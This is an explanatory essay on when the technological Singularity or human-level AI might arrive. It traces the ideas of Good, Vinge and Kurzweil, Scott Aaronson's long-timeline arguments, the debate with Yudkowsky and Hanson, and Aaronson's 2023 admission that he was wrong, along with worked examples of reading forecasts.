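# When Will the Singularity Come? The Case That Transformative AI Is Far Off, and the Evidence

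## What event are people dating when they give a date for the Singularity?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that people living before it cannot foresee life after it. Most writers on the Singularity expect machines smarter than people to bring it about. Since the 1960s, several have given dates for it, such as before 2001, between 2005 and 2030, and in 2045, but they were not all dating the same event. Someone who expects human-level machines within ten years and someone who expects the Singularity in twenty may be predicting the same future.

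### From Good to Kurzweil

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) made the argument that most later versions of the Singularity rest on. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought that people would more likely than not build it in the twentieth century, and he expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

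Good's argument doesn't specify how much each round of improvement adds or how long it takes. If each percentage gain is half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the machines' ability levels off about 21% above its starting point, so an explosion requires gains that shrink more slowly than this, if at all.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, used the word for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. He wrote that beyond this event "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He noted that John von Neumann had already spoken of a "singularity" in the 1950s, apparently with ordinary progress in mind. Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological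 improvement of the brain. Largely because computer hardware had improved steadily for decades, he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. A few researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than most of their colleagues believed. If they were right, a brain could have as much as ten billion times the computing power of a 1992 computer. Vinge thought that hardware progress might then level off and no machine would ever wake up.

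In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) popularized the idea and changed its meaning. He defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. This definition does not mention a superhuman machine, and a reviewer on the forum LessWrong found it vaguer than the older usage (*Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*).

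Kurzweil finds quantities that have grown exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period, and extends the curves. His best example is computing. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. Whenever one way of building computers reached its limits, another replaced it, from relays to vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits. He therefore expected the growth to continue beyond any single technology.

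Kurzweil then applied the same reasoning to technology as a whole, arguing that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting the first decade at twice the 2000 rate, the next at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times for the last, gives 20,460 years. Letting the rate rise smoothly instead gives about 15,000. The doubling time matters far more. If the rate doubles every twenty years, the century contains only about 900 years of progress.

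That doubling time is hard to check because there is no agreed unit for progress in general. The LessWrong reviewer suspected Kurzweil of picking technologies that suited him, and a commenter on the review pointed out that the speed record for manned aircraft dated from 1976. The curve for computing is much weaker evidence about medicine or transport than about computing itself.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from a projection of computer hardware. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs the calculation. Kurzweil projects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second. The world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing, so each year's new machines will add at least 10²⁶ computations per second, which is also his estimate for all living human brains combined. He does not call this the Singularity, because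 he thinks the expansion of intelligence will not yet be profound enough. He places the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ computations per second and a year's new hardware will exceed all human intelligence by a factor of a billion.

AI Impacts saw no clear reason to date the event to a billionfold excess rather than to parity. It also found that Kurzweil expects the software to arrive in time but never compares software and hardware progress in years. The growth rate is another difficulty. Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, says information technology doubles about every year, or grows by a factor of a billion in thirty years. At that steady pace, a billionfold gain that starts in the early 2030s ends in the early 2060s. For it to end by 2045, the doubling time has to keep shrinking, as he thinks it did throughout the twentieth century.

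Kurzweil also expects machines to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s, but he calls that only the precursor to the Singularity. The Singularity comes later, when machines redesign themselves too quickly for unenhanced people to follow. Penguin's description of a more recent book of his also separates the two events, with AI exceeding human levels by the end of this decade and the Singularity arriving by 2045. Quoting 2045 as Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is therefore wrong by about fifteen years. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) replied that he was not convinced the Singularity would come before 2045, or even before 2300.

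### Three ideas under one name

The word "Singularity" covered at least three separate ideas by 2007, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, distinguished them in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

Kurzweil's idea of accelerating change rests on the observation that technology speeds up its own progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim adds that progress follows smooth curves, which forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when particular technologies will arrive.

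Yudkowsky called Vinge's idea of an unforeseeable future the "event horizon." On this view, human brains have produced all progress so far, and the future will become different in kind once technology improves on those brains. The strong version of the view is that nobody can predict anything about that future. The argument is that a person must play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move, so only a superhuman mind could predict what superhuman minds will do.

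The intelligence explosion is Good's feedback loop. In its strong form, each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process runs at the speed of transistors until it reaches physical limits.

The three core claims fit together well, but the strong claims tend to exclude one another. Someone who describes the year 2099 by extending today's computing curve past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is predicting events that would be unpredictable under the strong event-horizon claim. They are also assuming that progress will stay on its old curve, although an intelligence explosion would push it off. Kurzweil openly accepts part of this conflict, since he thinks people can reason about life after the Singularity despite their limits.

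The distinction changes what a date refers to. For an intelligence explosion, it is when the feedback loop begins to sustain itself. For an unforeseeable future, it is when the first mind that surpasses ours arrives. Accelerating change has no natural threshold, because every point on an exponential curve looks like every other apart from its scale, so Kurzweil had to choose a multiple of human intelligence and defend the choice.

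One of these events can also happen without another. In *When Is "Soon"?*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines descendants who grow gradually more capable and live at a faster pace, until 300 years contain as much change as the last 100,000. In this scenario, no single machine becomes more capable than all the rest, and each generation has roughly as much power as the ones just before and after it. Researchers now also distinguish between types of intelligence explosion. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* separates a loop in which AI improves only software from wider loops that include chip design and chip production, where the delays are longer.

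### The milestones that forecasters date

Because "Singularity" covers so much, forecasters usually date narrower milestones. Human-level AI can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means much the same, although one author's test may be far stricter than another's. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Hanson quotes, sets an extreme standard for it, requiring a system as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that changes society or the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did.

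The step from one milestone to the next needs its own argument. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an intelligence explosion in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. A reader can accept an early date for human-level AI and still doubt that such systems would follow rapidly.

A single AI system can meet some of these definitions and fail others. Suppose that in 2031 a company finishes a system called Clerk, which can do any desk job, from tax law to software design, about as well as a typical professional in the field. Running it costs $5,000 an hour. Clerk is human-level AI. It is also AGI if the standard is typical professional performance, but not if the standard is outperforming nine professionals out of ten. It is not superintelligence, because the best people in every field still outperform it. Nor is it transformative,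 since few employers will pay $5,000 for an hour of average work. Conversely, a machine that could not do legal work or write good prose, but designed medicines and materials at a hundred times the present rate, might transform the economy without being human-level AI.

Suppose the price of running Clerk falls tenfold every three years. By 2037, an hour costs $50, which is competitive with a professional's wage. Firms then spend years reorganizing their work around the system, a process economists call diffusion, and economic growth departs from its historical pattern only in 2045. Three forecasters who foresaw all of this could still give the dates 2031, 2037 and 2045, because each interpreted the question as asking about a different event.

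The word "soon" is unclear in a similar way. Hanson recommends naming something that the event will happen before. For a patient with a fatal cancer, the number of years left matters mainly because it affects whether researchers will find a cure in time. Clerk's fourteen years between the first system and a changed economy would be ample time to train a new doctor but very little time to rebuild a pension system.

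### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. Nobody knows the year, so a forecast that spreads probability over many dates, and leaves some for "never", is better than one that names a single year. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of happening. People call a timeline short when the median is within about ten years, and long when it is several decades or more away.

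The table sets out an invented forecast for human-level AI, as one person might make it in late 2026.

| By the end of | Probability that it has arrived | Same forecast, assuming arrival by the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 15% | 19% |
| 2040 | 35% | 44% |
| 2050 | 50% | 63% |
| 2075 | 70% | 88% |
| 2100 | 80% | 100% |

This person's median is 2050, but on her own numbers the chance that human-level AI arrives in that particular year is about 1.5%, so a newspaper report that she "expects human-level AI in 2050" would be misleading. She gives 15% to the next five years, and her probability per year is higher now than it will be in the 2040s. That is reasonable if she thinks present methods will either succeed fairly soon or run into an obstacle that takes decades to remove. Another person with the same median might give the next five years 1%. It would be sensible for the two to prepare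 very differently, but a reader couldn't tell that from their medians alone.

The right-hand column is a conditional forecast, which assumes that human-level AI arrives by the end of 2100. She considers that 80% likely, so dividing each figure by 0.8 produces the new column, and the median moves from 2050 to about 2044. Her beliefs are the same in both columns. Quoting 2044 without the condition makes her sound more confident of an early arrival than she is, and hides the 20% chance she gives to human-level AI arriving after 2100 or never.

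The historical claims are easier to compare in these terms. Good thought his event was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, so his median was no later than 2000. Vinge gave a range and said he would be surprised by a date outside it, which could mean a 5% chance of being wrong or a 25% chance. Kurzweil named a single year without a range.

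## What did Scott Aaronson argue, and why did he later say he was wrong?

Scott Aaronson, then a young quantum computing theorist at MIT, wrote *The Singularity Is Far* a week after reading Kurzweil's book. He knew of no physical law against superintelligent machines or against copying a human brain onto a computer, and he agreed with Kurzweil that abolishing disease and death would be good. But they disagreed about the pace. Where Kurzweil saw steady progress with occasional interruptions, Aaronson saw "a few fragile and improbable victories" that malice, stupidity and greed could undo at any time.

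Aaronson's post contains two statements about the timing of different events. He guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia". He also doubted that a Singularity, which he considered a larger event, would happen before 2045, or even 2300. When a reader complained that the word "Singularity" was a moving target, he explained that he meant people overcoming death and misery, for example by uploading their brains to computers. Someone could abandon the guess about human-level AI and still doubt that uploading will happen by those dates.

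### Five reasons for working on other things

Aaronson gave five reasons for not devoting his life to the Singularity. Two of them, the unanswered prerequisite questions and his experience of AI research, bear on when it will come. The other three are about how to spend one's time, or what to expect if it does come.

His argument rested mainly on easier questions that nobody could yet answer. He reasoned from the example of P versus NP, the central open problem in his field, which is whether a computer that can quickly check a solution can always find one quickly too. In 2016 he told the science journalist John Horgan, in Scientific American's *Scott Aaronson Answers Every Ridiculously Big Question I Throw at Him*, that almost nobody attacks the problem directly. Researchers work on much weaker statements that they also don't know how to prove. In the 1970s, the 1990s and 2007, somebody showed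 each time that a promising family of methods could not settle the main question. Aaronson wrote in 2008 that people trained in such a field learn to answer "How can we build a human-level AI?" with a smaller question that someone probably has to settle first, and to hedge if anyone asks how long the big question will take.

This is a weak reason to expect a long wait. Unanswered questions make success next year unlikely, but we can't use them to judge whether it will take fifty years or five thousand. Aaronson's examples range from about 350 years for Fermat's Last Theorem to two millennia for the proof that nobody can square the circle, and he granted that even the greatest mathematicians could say little in advance about how far off a solution was. The comparison also assumes that people must understand intelligence before they can build it. Mathematicians are trying to produce the explanation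 itself, but engineers can sometimes build a working machine years before anyone can explain why it works.

Aaronson also argued that distant goals tend to turn out to be misconceived, because the longer people take to reach a goal, the more chances they have to discover why it was the wrong one. He could not say what discovery might make brain uploading look like a prejudice of the early twenty-first century, but he thought the lack of a known objection counts for less the further ahead one looks. He asked whether anyone before 1950 had written a forecast of the twenty-first century that did not now seem quaint. A reader suggested an 1889 novel by Julius Vogel, a former prime minister of New Zealand, in which women hold high office, everybody travels by air and politicians send instant messages from their desks.

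The argument about misconceived goals assumes that human-level AI is far off. If it is twenty years away, there is little time to find out that it was the wrong goal. The argument can lower the chance that anyone ever uploads a brain, but it can't show that human-level AI is far off.

It is also hard to reconcile with Aaronson's guess, as a commenter named Michael Vassar noticed. Vassar wrote that people have reached few goals through centuries of steady work and essentially none through millennia of it. In response, Aaronson restored a phrase he had cut from his draft, "with the obvious potential for black swans along the way", meaning unforeseen events that change the whole question. If no black swan came, AI seemed centuries or millennia away to him, but he called the absence of black swans "far from a safe assumption". Quoting the guess without that condition makes him sound more certain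 than he was.

Aaronson's argument from comparative advantage concerns only how he should spend his time. He argued that capable people were already saying what little there was to say about the Singularity, so he could leave the subject to them, just as he could leave worrying about asteroids to others. The strength of this argument depends on when the Singularity will come. The following year, in a discussion with his readers in *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson conceded that obsession would be sensible for anyone who believed both that the Singularity was near and that present actions had a fighting chance of affecting it in predictable ways.

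#### The Doomsday Argument

The Doomsday Argument is a probabilistic argument about how many people will ever live. Suppose that about 100 billion people have been born so far, and compare a short future, in which humanity dies out after 200 billion births, with a long one, in which it spreads through the galaxy and reaches 200 trillion. If you regard yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, your chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in two in the short future and one in 2,000 in the long one. Someone who initially thought the two futures equally likely should now favour the short one by 1,000 to 1.

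Aaronson imagined civilizations all over the universe that grow exponentially until they exhaust their planets and destroy themselves. If a population doubles every generation, about half of everyone ever born belongs to the last generation and about seven-eighths to the last three. Almost every conscious being would then live just before the collapse, so people who seem to be approaching one should not be surprised to find themselves there. Aaronson had read the rebuttals to this argument, and the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and took from the argument only "a certain check on futurian optimism".

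Critics of the argument usually attack the random draw, because there is no agreed rule for whom to include in it. Aaronson included the beings that might exist after a Singularity because they would think as people do, only much faster, so he took seriously the question of why he was not one of them. Another commenter on his post, Mitchell Porter, pointed out that unconscious things may vastly outnumber conscious ones. If so, the same reasoning would make it extremely unlikely for anyone to be aware of their own existence.

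If the Doomsday Argument is sound, it counts against a long and populous future after the Singularity, but it doesn't favour a late date for AI. A machine that killed everyone in 2040 would fit the argument as well as a famine that did the same. Vassar thought the argument should make people take advanced technology more seriously. A civilization that collapses and slowly recovers still adds many people to the total, whereas nanotechnology or advanced biotechnology could let small groups cause human extinction.

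#### His experience of AI research

Aaronson's direct evidence about the date came from his own work in AI. At twelve he tried to write a program that would pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. He finished the user interface but got stuck on the part that was supposed to understand the question. At Cornell he programmed robots to play football and learned a lot about getting them to pass a ball, but little about intelligence. He then began graduate work at Berkeley with a focus on machine learning before switching to quantum computing. His impression was that the field was making exciting progress but had a very long way to go before it could replicate what evolution had produced over a billion years.

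Aaronson also argued that enthusiasts and critics of AI both tend to assume a field must either be failing or be on track to reach its ultimate goal within our lifetimes. He saw no support for this in the history of science. He was right that progress alone doesn't show that a goal is near, but it doesn't show that the goal is far away either. His timescale of centuries and millennia came from his own impression of a field he had left several years earlier.

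One commenter, William Newman, reached a very different date by estimating how complicated a learning machine's design would need to be. From the number of genes that control the layout of a baby's brain, he guessed that a machine able to learn as well as a baby would need a design no more complicated than the Unix operating system. He argued that, in past cases, workable designs had usually followed within about ten years of affordable hardware. He expected hardware to match the brain within a decade, so he predicted human-level learning by about 2028. The length of a design is a poor guide to how hard it is to discover, which weakens his estimate. Still, he based his date on quantities that other people could check, which Aaronson had not done.

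#### A world that was slowing down

Aaronson also doubted that technology in general was accelerating. In the comments he predicted that the twenty-first century would see much less technological change than the twentieth. He thought the average American's life had changed far more between 1900 and 1950 than between 1950 and 2000, and that transport, construction, power generation and medicine had improved "depressingly little" in the second period. Astronauts had stopped going to the Moon. Single processor cores had more or less stopped getting faster, so further gains would have to come from running many in parallel, which has diminishing returns for many kinds of problem.

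This is good evidence against Kurzweil's claim that all kinds of progress speed up together, but much weaker evidence about AI, which could advance quickly while aircraft stayed the same. Neural networks also turned out to be an exception to the point about parallel processors. Training one consists largely of multiplications that thousands of processors can do at the same time, so neural networks were little affected when single cores stopped getting faster.

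### The ceiling on computation

Aaronson had theoretical doubts about one part of the Singularity idea, the expectation among some writers that future minds will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. A comparable gap in computer science separates finite automata from Turing machines. A finite automaton is a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, and it cannot check whether a text of any length contains as many closing brackets as opening ones. A Turing machine, which has unlimited memory, can do this and vastly more. But there seem to be no machines that stand as far above Turing machines as Turing machines stand above finite automata. According to the Church–Turing thesis, every computer above a certain threshold can simulate every other, although some are slower.

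If minds resemble computers in this respect, people are already above the threshold. A mind that ran ten thousand times as fast as ours would be impressive, but Aaronson thought we could still understand its history "by playing it in extreme slow motion".

This is limited comfort, because a machine thinking ten thousand times faster than a human would get through a century of thought in less than four days, and a person would need the whole century to follow it. The thesis describes what machines can compute when time and memory don't matter, but both matter a great deal in a contest or an emergency.

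Anna Salamon, who later wrote about the intelligence explosion with Luke Muehlhauser, doubted that the threshold separates people from other animals. A person with some training and a pen and paper can imitate any computer, but one could probably also condition mice, or engineer microbes, to carry out a simple universal rule if they had something to record their results on. Aaronson admitted that his analogy was "not all that strong", but kept the weaker claim that people, unlike other animals, can take in an arbitrary program.

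He seems to have relied on the ceiling less as time went on. In 2009 he said the laws of physics allow machines that are to us as we are to ants, and in 2016 he made the same comparison with garden slugs. The ceiling counts against the strong event-horizon claim, but it never had any bearing on when the singularity would come. An intelligence explosion could happen below the ceiling, since the feedback loop needs only designers that are faster and better than we are.

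### Replies from Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky replied in the comments under *The Singularity Is Far* that Aaronson was mistaking ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far off. We know enough about making a star out of hydrogen to be fairly sure that there is no clever shortcut, but we have no such knowledge about intelligence. A problem feels very hard to anyone who doesn't know how to solve it, whether the solution is five years away or five hundred. Yudkowsky wrote that flight and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible a century before they were achieved, and still looked that way five years before.

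Aaronson disputed the example of atomic energy. He said physicists in the 1930s had quickly understood that a bomb was possible, but only for a country willing to turn itself into a uranium-enrichment factory, as Niels Bohr put it. Vassar answered that, according to a biography of the physicist Leo Szilard, most physicists still thought a nuclear chain reaction impossible as late as 1939. The two accounts can be reconciled by the timing of the discovery. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus at the end of 1938, and once physicists understood this, they could make sensible estimates. The first bomb exploded six and a half years after the Berlin discovery. On Aaronson's reading, experts can see a breakthrough coming, but perhaps only a few years ahead.

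Aaronson thought the real disagreement was that Yudkowsky expected AI to have a "key", a single insight that would unlock the problem. Aaronson compared AI to cancer or climate change, a problem with a million little keys that open doors with more little keys behind them. He allowed that somebody might find a big key the following year, just as extraterrestrials might send a message or Russia or China might conquer the world. He gave all of these events low probabilities, though he didn't know how to calculate them.

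Robin Hanson replied on his own blog in *Aaronson on Singularity*. He agreed with much of the post, including the claim that hand-programmed AI was very hard and far off. But he expected machines to reach human level through whole brain emulation, in which engineers scan a brain in detail and run a copy of it on a computer. He thought this likely "within a half century or so", or by about 2058. If he was right, Aaronson could infer little about the date from the difficulty of programming intelligence by hand.

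Hanson also rejected ignorance as a reason to leave the subject alone. Study can reduce ignorance, and he believed his own work had shown this. He argued that most academics avoided the subject because they found it silly, so the lack of good work on it didn't show that good work was impossible. He didn't object to Aaronson's hope that the Enlightenment would reach the rest of humanity first, but said that people can't choose the order in which technologies arrive. He wanted to study the subject to avoid being "blind-sided by what does in fact happen". One of Hanson's readers complained that Aaronson had started by wishing that the Singularity wouldn't happen yet and had then collected unconnected reasons to support that wish. Aaronson had come close to admitting this when he wrote that emotion coloured his own view as much as it coloured Kurzweil's.

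### The dialogue of 2009

The following year Yudkowsky and Aaronson recorded a conversation, transcribed as *Eliezer and Scott Aaronson on*. Yudkowsky expected an AI that could improve itself within one to ten decades, probably towards the lower end. Pressed for a number, Aaronson said that "a few thousand years" seemed more reasonable. Yudkowsky pointed out that this was four to six times as long as the period since Galileo, and Aaronson agreed.

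Aaronson's evidence was the previous fifty years of AI research. He recalled that researchers in the 1960s had treated computer vision as a summer project for an undergraduate, and had since learned that they were competing with a billion years of evolution. The episode is fair evidence that AI experts can badly underestimate a problem, which supports some scepticism about confident short timelines. But it doesn't justify predicting a delay of millennia rather than decades.

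Aaronson then explained that by "a few thousand years" he meant that his "uncertainty is in the exponent". He did not know whether the wait was closer to 10³ or to 10⁴ years, and it might be hundreds of years or tens of thousands. Yudkowsky replied that someone who really spread probability evenly over the exponent should expect a wait about as long as AI research had already lasted, some fifty or sixty years. Aaronson said that he did not mean it so literally.

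Aaronson presented his range as an expression of ignorance, but it began at hundreds of years, which excluded a wait of decades. Someone who had no idea how long AI would take would have had to extend the range downwards as well as upwards.

Yudkowsky next suggested that building intelligence felt extremely hard to Aaronson, so when asked for a number of years, he chose one that sounded equally impressive instead of estimating the time it would take. "I think that's basically correct," Aaronson replied. He was willing to reason with probabilities when he understood the possible outcomes, but he didn't think he understood them here, so he had given a number "as a game".

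After this concession, Aaronson's figure of a few thousand years can't be treated as a considered forecast. Short timelines deserve the same suspicion, because a person who finds AI exciting and tractable may just as easily turn that feeling into an estimate of twenty years. Aaronson mentioned the obvious retort, asking where Yudkowsky got his own estimate, but dropped it as perhaps too glib. The question was fair, because only a year earlier Yudkowsky had written that breakthroughs in basic research are very hard to time in either direction.

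Yudkowsky had written of nine people in a basement who work out some mathematics that suddenly produces a superintelligence. Aaronson said in the conversation that he doubted AI would arrive this way, but that if it did, he had no intuition that it couldn't happen within twenty years. Most technological change that he knew of came from a worldwide effort, not from a small group working in secret, with the Manhattan Project as a rare exception. His long timeline therefore depended on believing both that AI would come through a broad public effort and that such an effort would be slow.

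Aaronson also expected a broad effort to give warning, with AI reaching the level of an ant, then of a frog, and then a series of further stages before anything superhuman. Yudkowsky answered that AI had already passed the ant and was heading for the frog, and Aaronson asked him how anyone could judge that. They were looking at the same machines in the same year and could not agree on whether AI had reached the lowest stage. Intermediate stages can serve as a warning only if people agree beforehand on what counts as reaching one.

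### No timetable in 2016

In the Scientific American interview, Horgan asked Aaronson whether he believed in the Singularity. Aaronson replied that people might eventually have to worry about superhuman AI if civilization lasted long enough, but he no longer mentioned thousands of years. He said the dates his friends in the Singularity community gave for human-level AI had always struck him as "on the aggressive side", but he had no alternative date, or even a probability distribution, that he felt more confident in.

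He still drew the same practical conclusion. The date was so uncertain that he couldn't see how estimates of it could usefully guide anyone's actions. He thought research meant to make AI safe might make things worse, by uncovering the secrets of AI too early or by giving people a false sense of security, and that without rigorous mathematics or experiments he would have no way of noticing the mistake. The Singularity was not among his ten biggest worries, and he thought other dangers, such as global warming, shortages of fresh water and nuclear-armed theocrats, would probably need attention first.

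He made one exception, saying that if humanity had to get something right on the first attempt ten years from now, it would have no choice but to try. His decision to leave the problem alone therefore depended on his thinking human-level AI was unlikely within ten years, even though he had just declined to give any probabilities. Someone who put the chance at 10% would have had a reason to work on the problem.

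Two stronger claims can be inferred from what Aaronson wrote and said between 2008 and 2016. First, he expected no Singularity in his lifetime unless a black swan came. He turned 27 in 2008, and a wait of many centuries would outlast him. Second, each decade brings the Singularity only slightly nearer. If 3,000 years of steady work remain, a decade completes about a third of one percent of it.

### What he took back in 2023

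In 2023 people who feared that AI would destroy humanity circulated the old dialogue on Twitter to ridicule Aaronson. In *On being wrong about AI*, he accepted their main criticism, that he should have taken more seriously the prospect that AI might start to transform civilization "within the next decade" and not merely at some point. He then defended his past self and explained where he had gone wrong.

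Aaronson began his defence with how the progress had come about. Yudkowsky had expected someone to find a revolutionary key, and nobody did. AI improved through the scaling of neural networks, which means training larger networks on more data with more computation. Neither Aaronson nor Yudkowsky had expected this, and the progress did not come from Hanson's brain emulation either. In 2008 and 2009, all three had reasoned from a particular picture of how people would build AI. Aaronson's belief in a broad effort with visible stages held up better than Yudkowsky's belief in a key. But Aaronson's long timeline also depended on his belief that a broad effort must be slow, which did not hold up.

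Aaronson also pointed out that nearly everyone, including most AI experts, had failed to predict the rise of neural networks from about 2012 onwards. Kurzweil was the notable exception, but his other forecasts, such as a Singularity around 2045, were so "absurdly precise" that Aaronson had not believed any sound method could lie behind them. Peter Norvig, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, described a similar conflict in the comments. Some of Kurzweil's predictions seemed wildly optimistic and thinly supported to him, yet many had come true, more than had of Norvig's own. Aaronson had good grounds for rejecting Kurzweil's method, but that only removed one reason to believe Kurzweil's conclusion. It did not make the conclusion improbable, as Aaronson had assumed.

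He also said that even with hindsight he knew of no principle that should have led him to foresee what happened. Researchers still could not explain the success of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, well enough to predict which abilities will emerge at which size. Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, added that the theory of 2010 had suggested no method could achieve such progress in the foreseeable future. He concluded that the field had overestimated both its theory and the complexity of human intelligence.

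These remarks undercut the reason Aaronson had relied on most in 2008. The theoretical questions that looked like prerequisites for human-level AI were still unanswered in 2023, yet engineers had made enormous progress without answering them. P versus NP was a poor model because nobody can make progress on a proof by building a larger one and seeing what it does. Some prerequisites may be real, and a system could still be held up by one, but we can't assume a question must be answered first just because nobody has answered it.

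Aaronson also recalled something that weakens his claim that he could not have known. In 2014 journalists were writing about a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which he considered little better than ELIZA, a simple conversation program from the 1960s. It occurred to him that someone could now build a vastly better chatbot by training it on all the text on the Internet. He wondered why the experts weren't trying this and assumed they had a good reason. This was a passing thought rather than a forecast, but it shows that an outsider could identify the experiment that mattered several years before it succeeded, and that deference to specialists kept him from taking it seriously.

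Aaronson changed his mind quickly when the evidence came. During the pandemic he became convinced that a revolution in AI that generates text and images was imminent, and he took a job at OpenAI, where he ended up spending two years on the theory of AI safety. Other people told him that GPT-3, the company's 2020 language model, was just another ELIZA, but he refused to invent reasons to dismiss it. In a sense, he had received the warning he predicted in 2009, though it was a program that wrote fluent prose rather than an artificial frog, and it came without the centuries of notice he had expected.

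#### The burden of proof

In 2009, Aaronson believed he was being radically uncertain. He still thinks he was right "in a sense" that no trend allowed anyone to say roughly what year human-level AI would arrive. But he now says his reasoning was mistaken, because he placed the burden of proof only on people who predicted a dramatic change and not on people who predicted none. He compares this with the early weeks of 2020, when most of the world made the same mistake about COVID. He concludes that radical ignorance is no excuse for assuming, in practice, that everything will stay basically the same.

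The diagnosis fits what he said in 2008 and 2016. In 2008 he argued that if the Singularity was many centuries away, nobody could know how to prepare for it. In 2016 he no longer mentioned centuries and claimed only to be uncertain about the timing, but he reached the same decision. Since his decision didn't change, he was treating not knowing when the Singularity would come as if it meant the Singularity was far away.

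Aaronson's lesson is that a forecast of "no change soon" needs evidence. It doesn't give a new date or support a forecast of "great change soon", so someone with no evidence about when AI will arrive shouldn't be confident that it will come within five years. Aaronson stopped treating the next decade or two as safe to ignore, but he did not claim in 2023 that the Singularity was near, and he did not retract his doubt that anyone would upload a brain before 2300.

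Aaronson was also wary of his own numbers. When critics objected that he had put the chance of superintelligent AI destroying humanity at only 2%, he answered with mock rigour that he had taken the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of two probabilities. One was about 50%, which his friends among the AI pessimists might consider sane, and the other was about 0.1%, which all his other friends might. The 2% therefore reflects the opinions of people he knows, much as his earlier estimate of a few thousand years reflected how hard AI felt. He wondered whether he should admit that he is no forecaster and refuse to make predictions.

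Aaronson reported that many of his academic colleagues confidently expected large language models to plateau soon, as developers ran out of Internet text to train them on. These colleagues thought the models might still automate most white-collar work, but that this would reflect the drudgery of the work more than the power of AI. They also thought the models would never reach the highest human creativity, because they could only recombine old ideas and not produce fundamentally new ones. Aaronson said he did not know whether they were right.

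## How much should a decade of progress shorten a distant forecast?

Aaronson guessed that human-level AI is a few thousand years away. Someone who believes this can watch a decade of impressive results and keep nearly the same forecast, because if 3,000 years remain, a decade is only a third of one percent of the wait. Aaronson never set out this argument in full, but it follows from his guess.

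The same reasoning is sound for the space probe Voyager 1, which will take about 40,000 years to pass near another star. Engineers know how far it has to go and how fast it is moving, and an ordinary decade changes neither figure. But nobody has measured the distance to human-level AI or how fast researchers are approaching it.

### Time remaining and arrival date

If a forecaster in 2009 expected AI to take 3,000 years, and the next ten years went exactly as expected, 2,990 years would remain in 2019 and the arrival date would still be 5009. If the forecast had been 30 years, 20 would remain and the date would still be 2039. A decade that goes as expected doesn't change the arrival date, whether it is a third of the wait or a third of one percent.

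A forecaster should change her arrival date only when something surprises her, because the date already accounts for the progress she expected. If she thinks the next decade's results will probably persuade her that AI is nearer, she should move the date earlier now. The decade argument therefore reaches the right conclusion about an unsurprising decade, but not because of the fraction of the wait that has passed. After a surprising decade, that fraction is no guide to how far she should move the date.

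Each decade that passes without human-level AI is also weak evidence that it will arrive later. The invented forecaster from earlier gave it a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2031 and a 50% chance by the end of 2050. If 2031 passes without it, the 85% she had put on later dates becomes 100%, and her median moves from 2050 to about 2059. Her median moves because the earliest dates have been ruled out, even though nothing has gone wrong with AI research.

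### If the speed changes

The figure of a third of one percent assumes that researchers do the same amount of work every decade. Suppose human-level AI requires 100 units of work and researchers complete one unit in the first decade. At that speed, they need 1,000 years. If their speed doubles every decade, they complete 1 unit, then 2, then 4, and have finished 63 after sixty years. They finish the remaining 37 by about year 66.

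After the first decade, both projects are 1% done, and nobody could tell from the work completed which has 990 years left and which has about 56. The speed doesn't have to keep growing to make a large difference. If it doubles four times and then stays constant, the whole project takes about 93 years. If it doubles only once a century, the project takes about 340. If it halves every decade, researchers never get beyond 2% of the work.

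In the comments on *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson explained that a literal singularity would require growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. If the first doubling takes ten years, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. He thought this was far too optimistic about technology, but he granted that ordinary exponential growth would also have spectacular consequences if it continued for a century.

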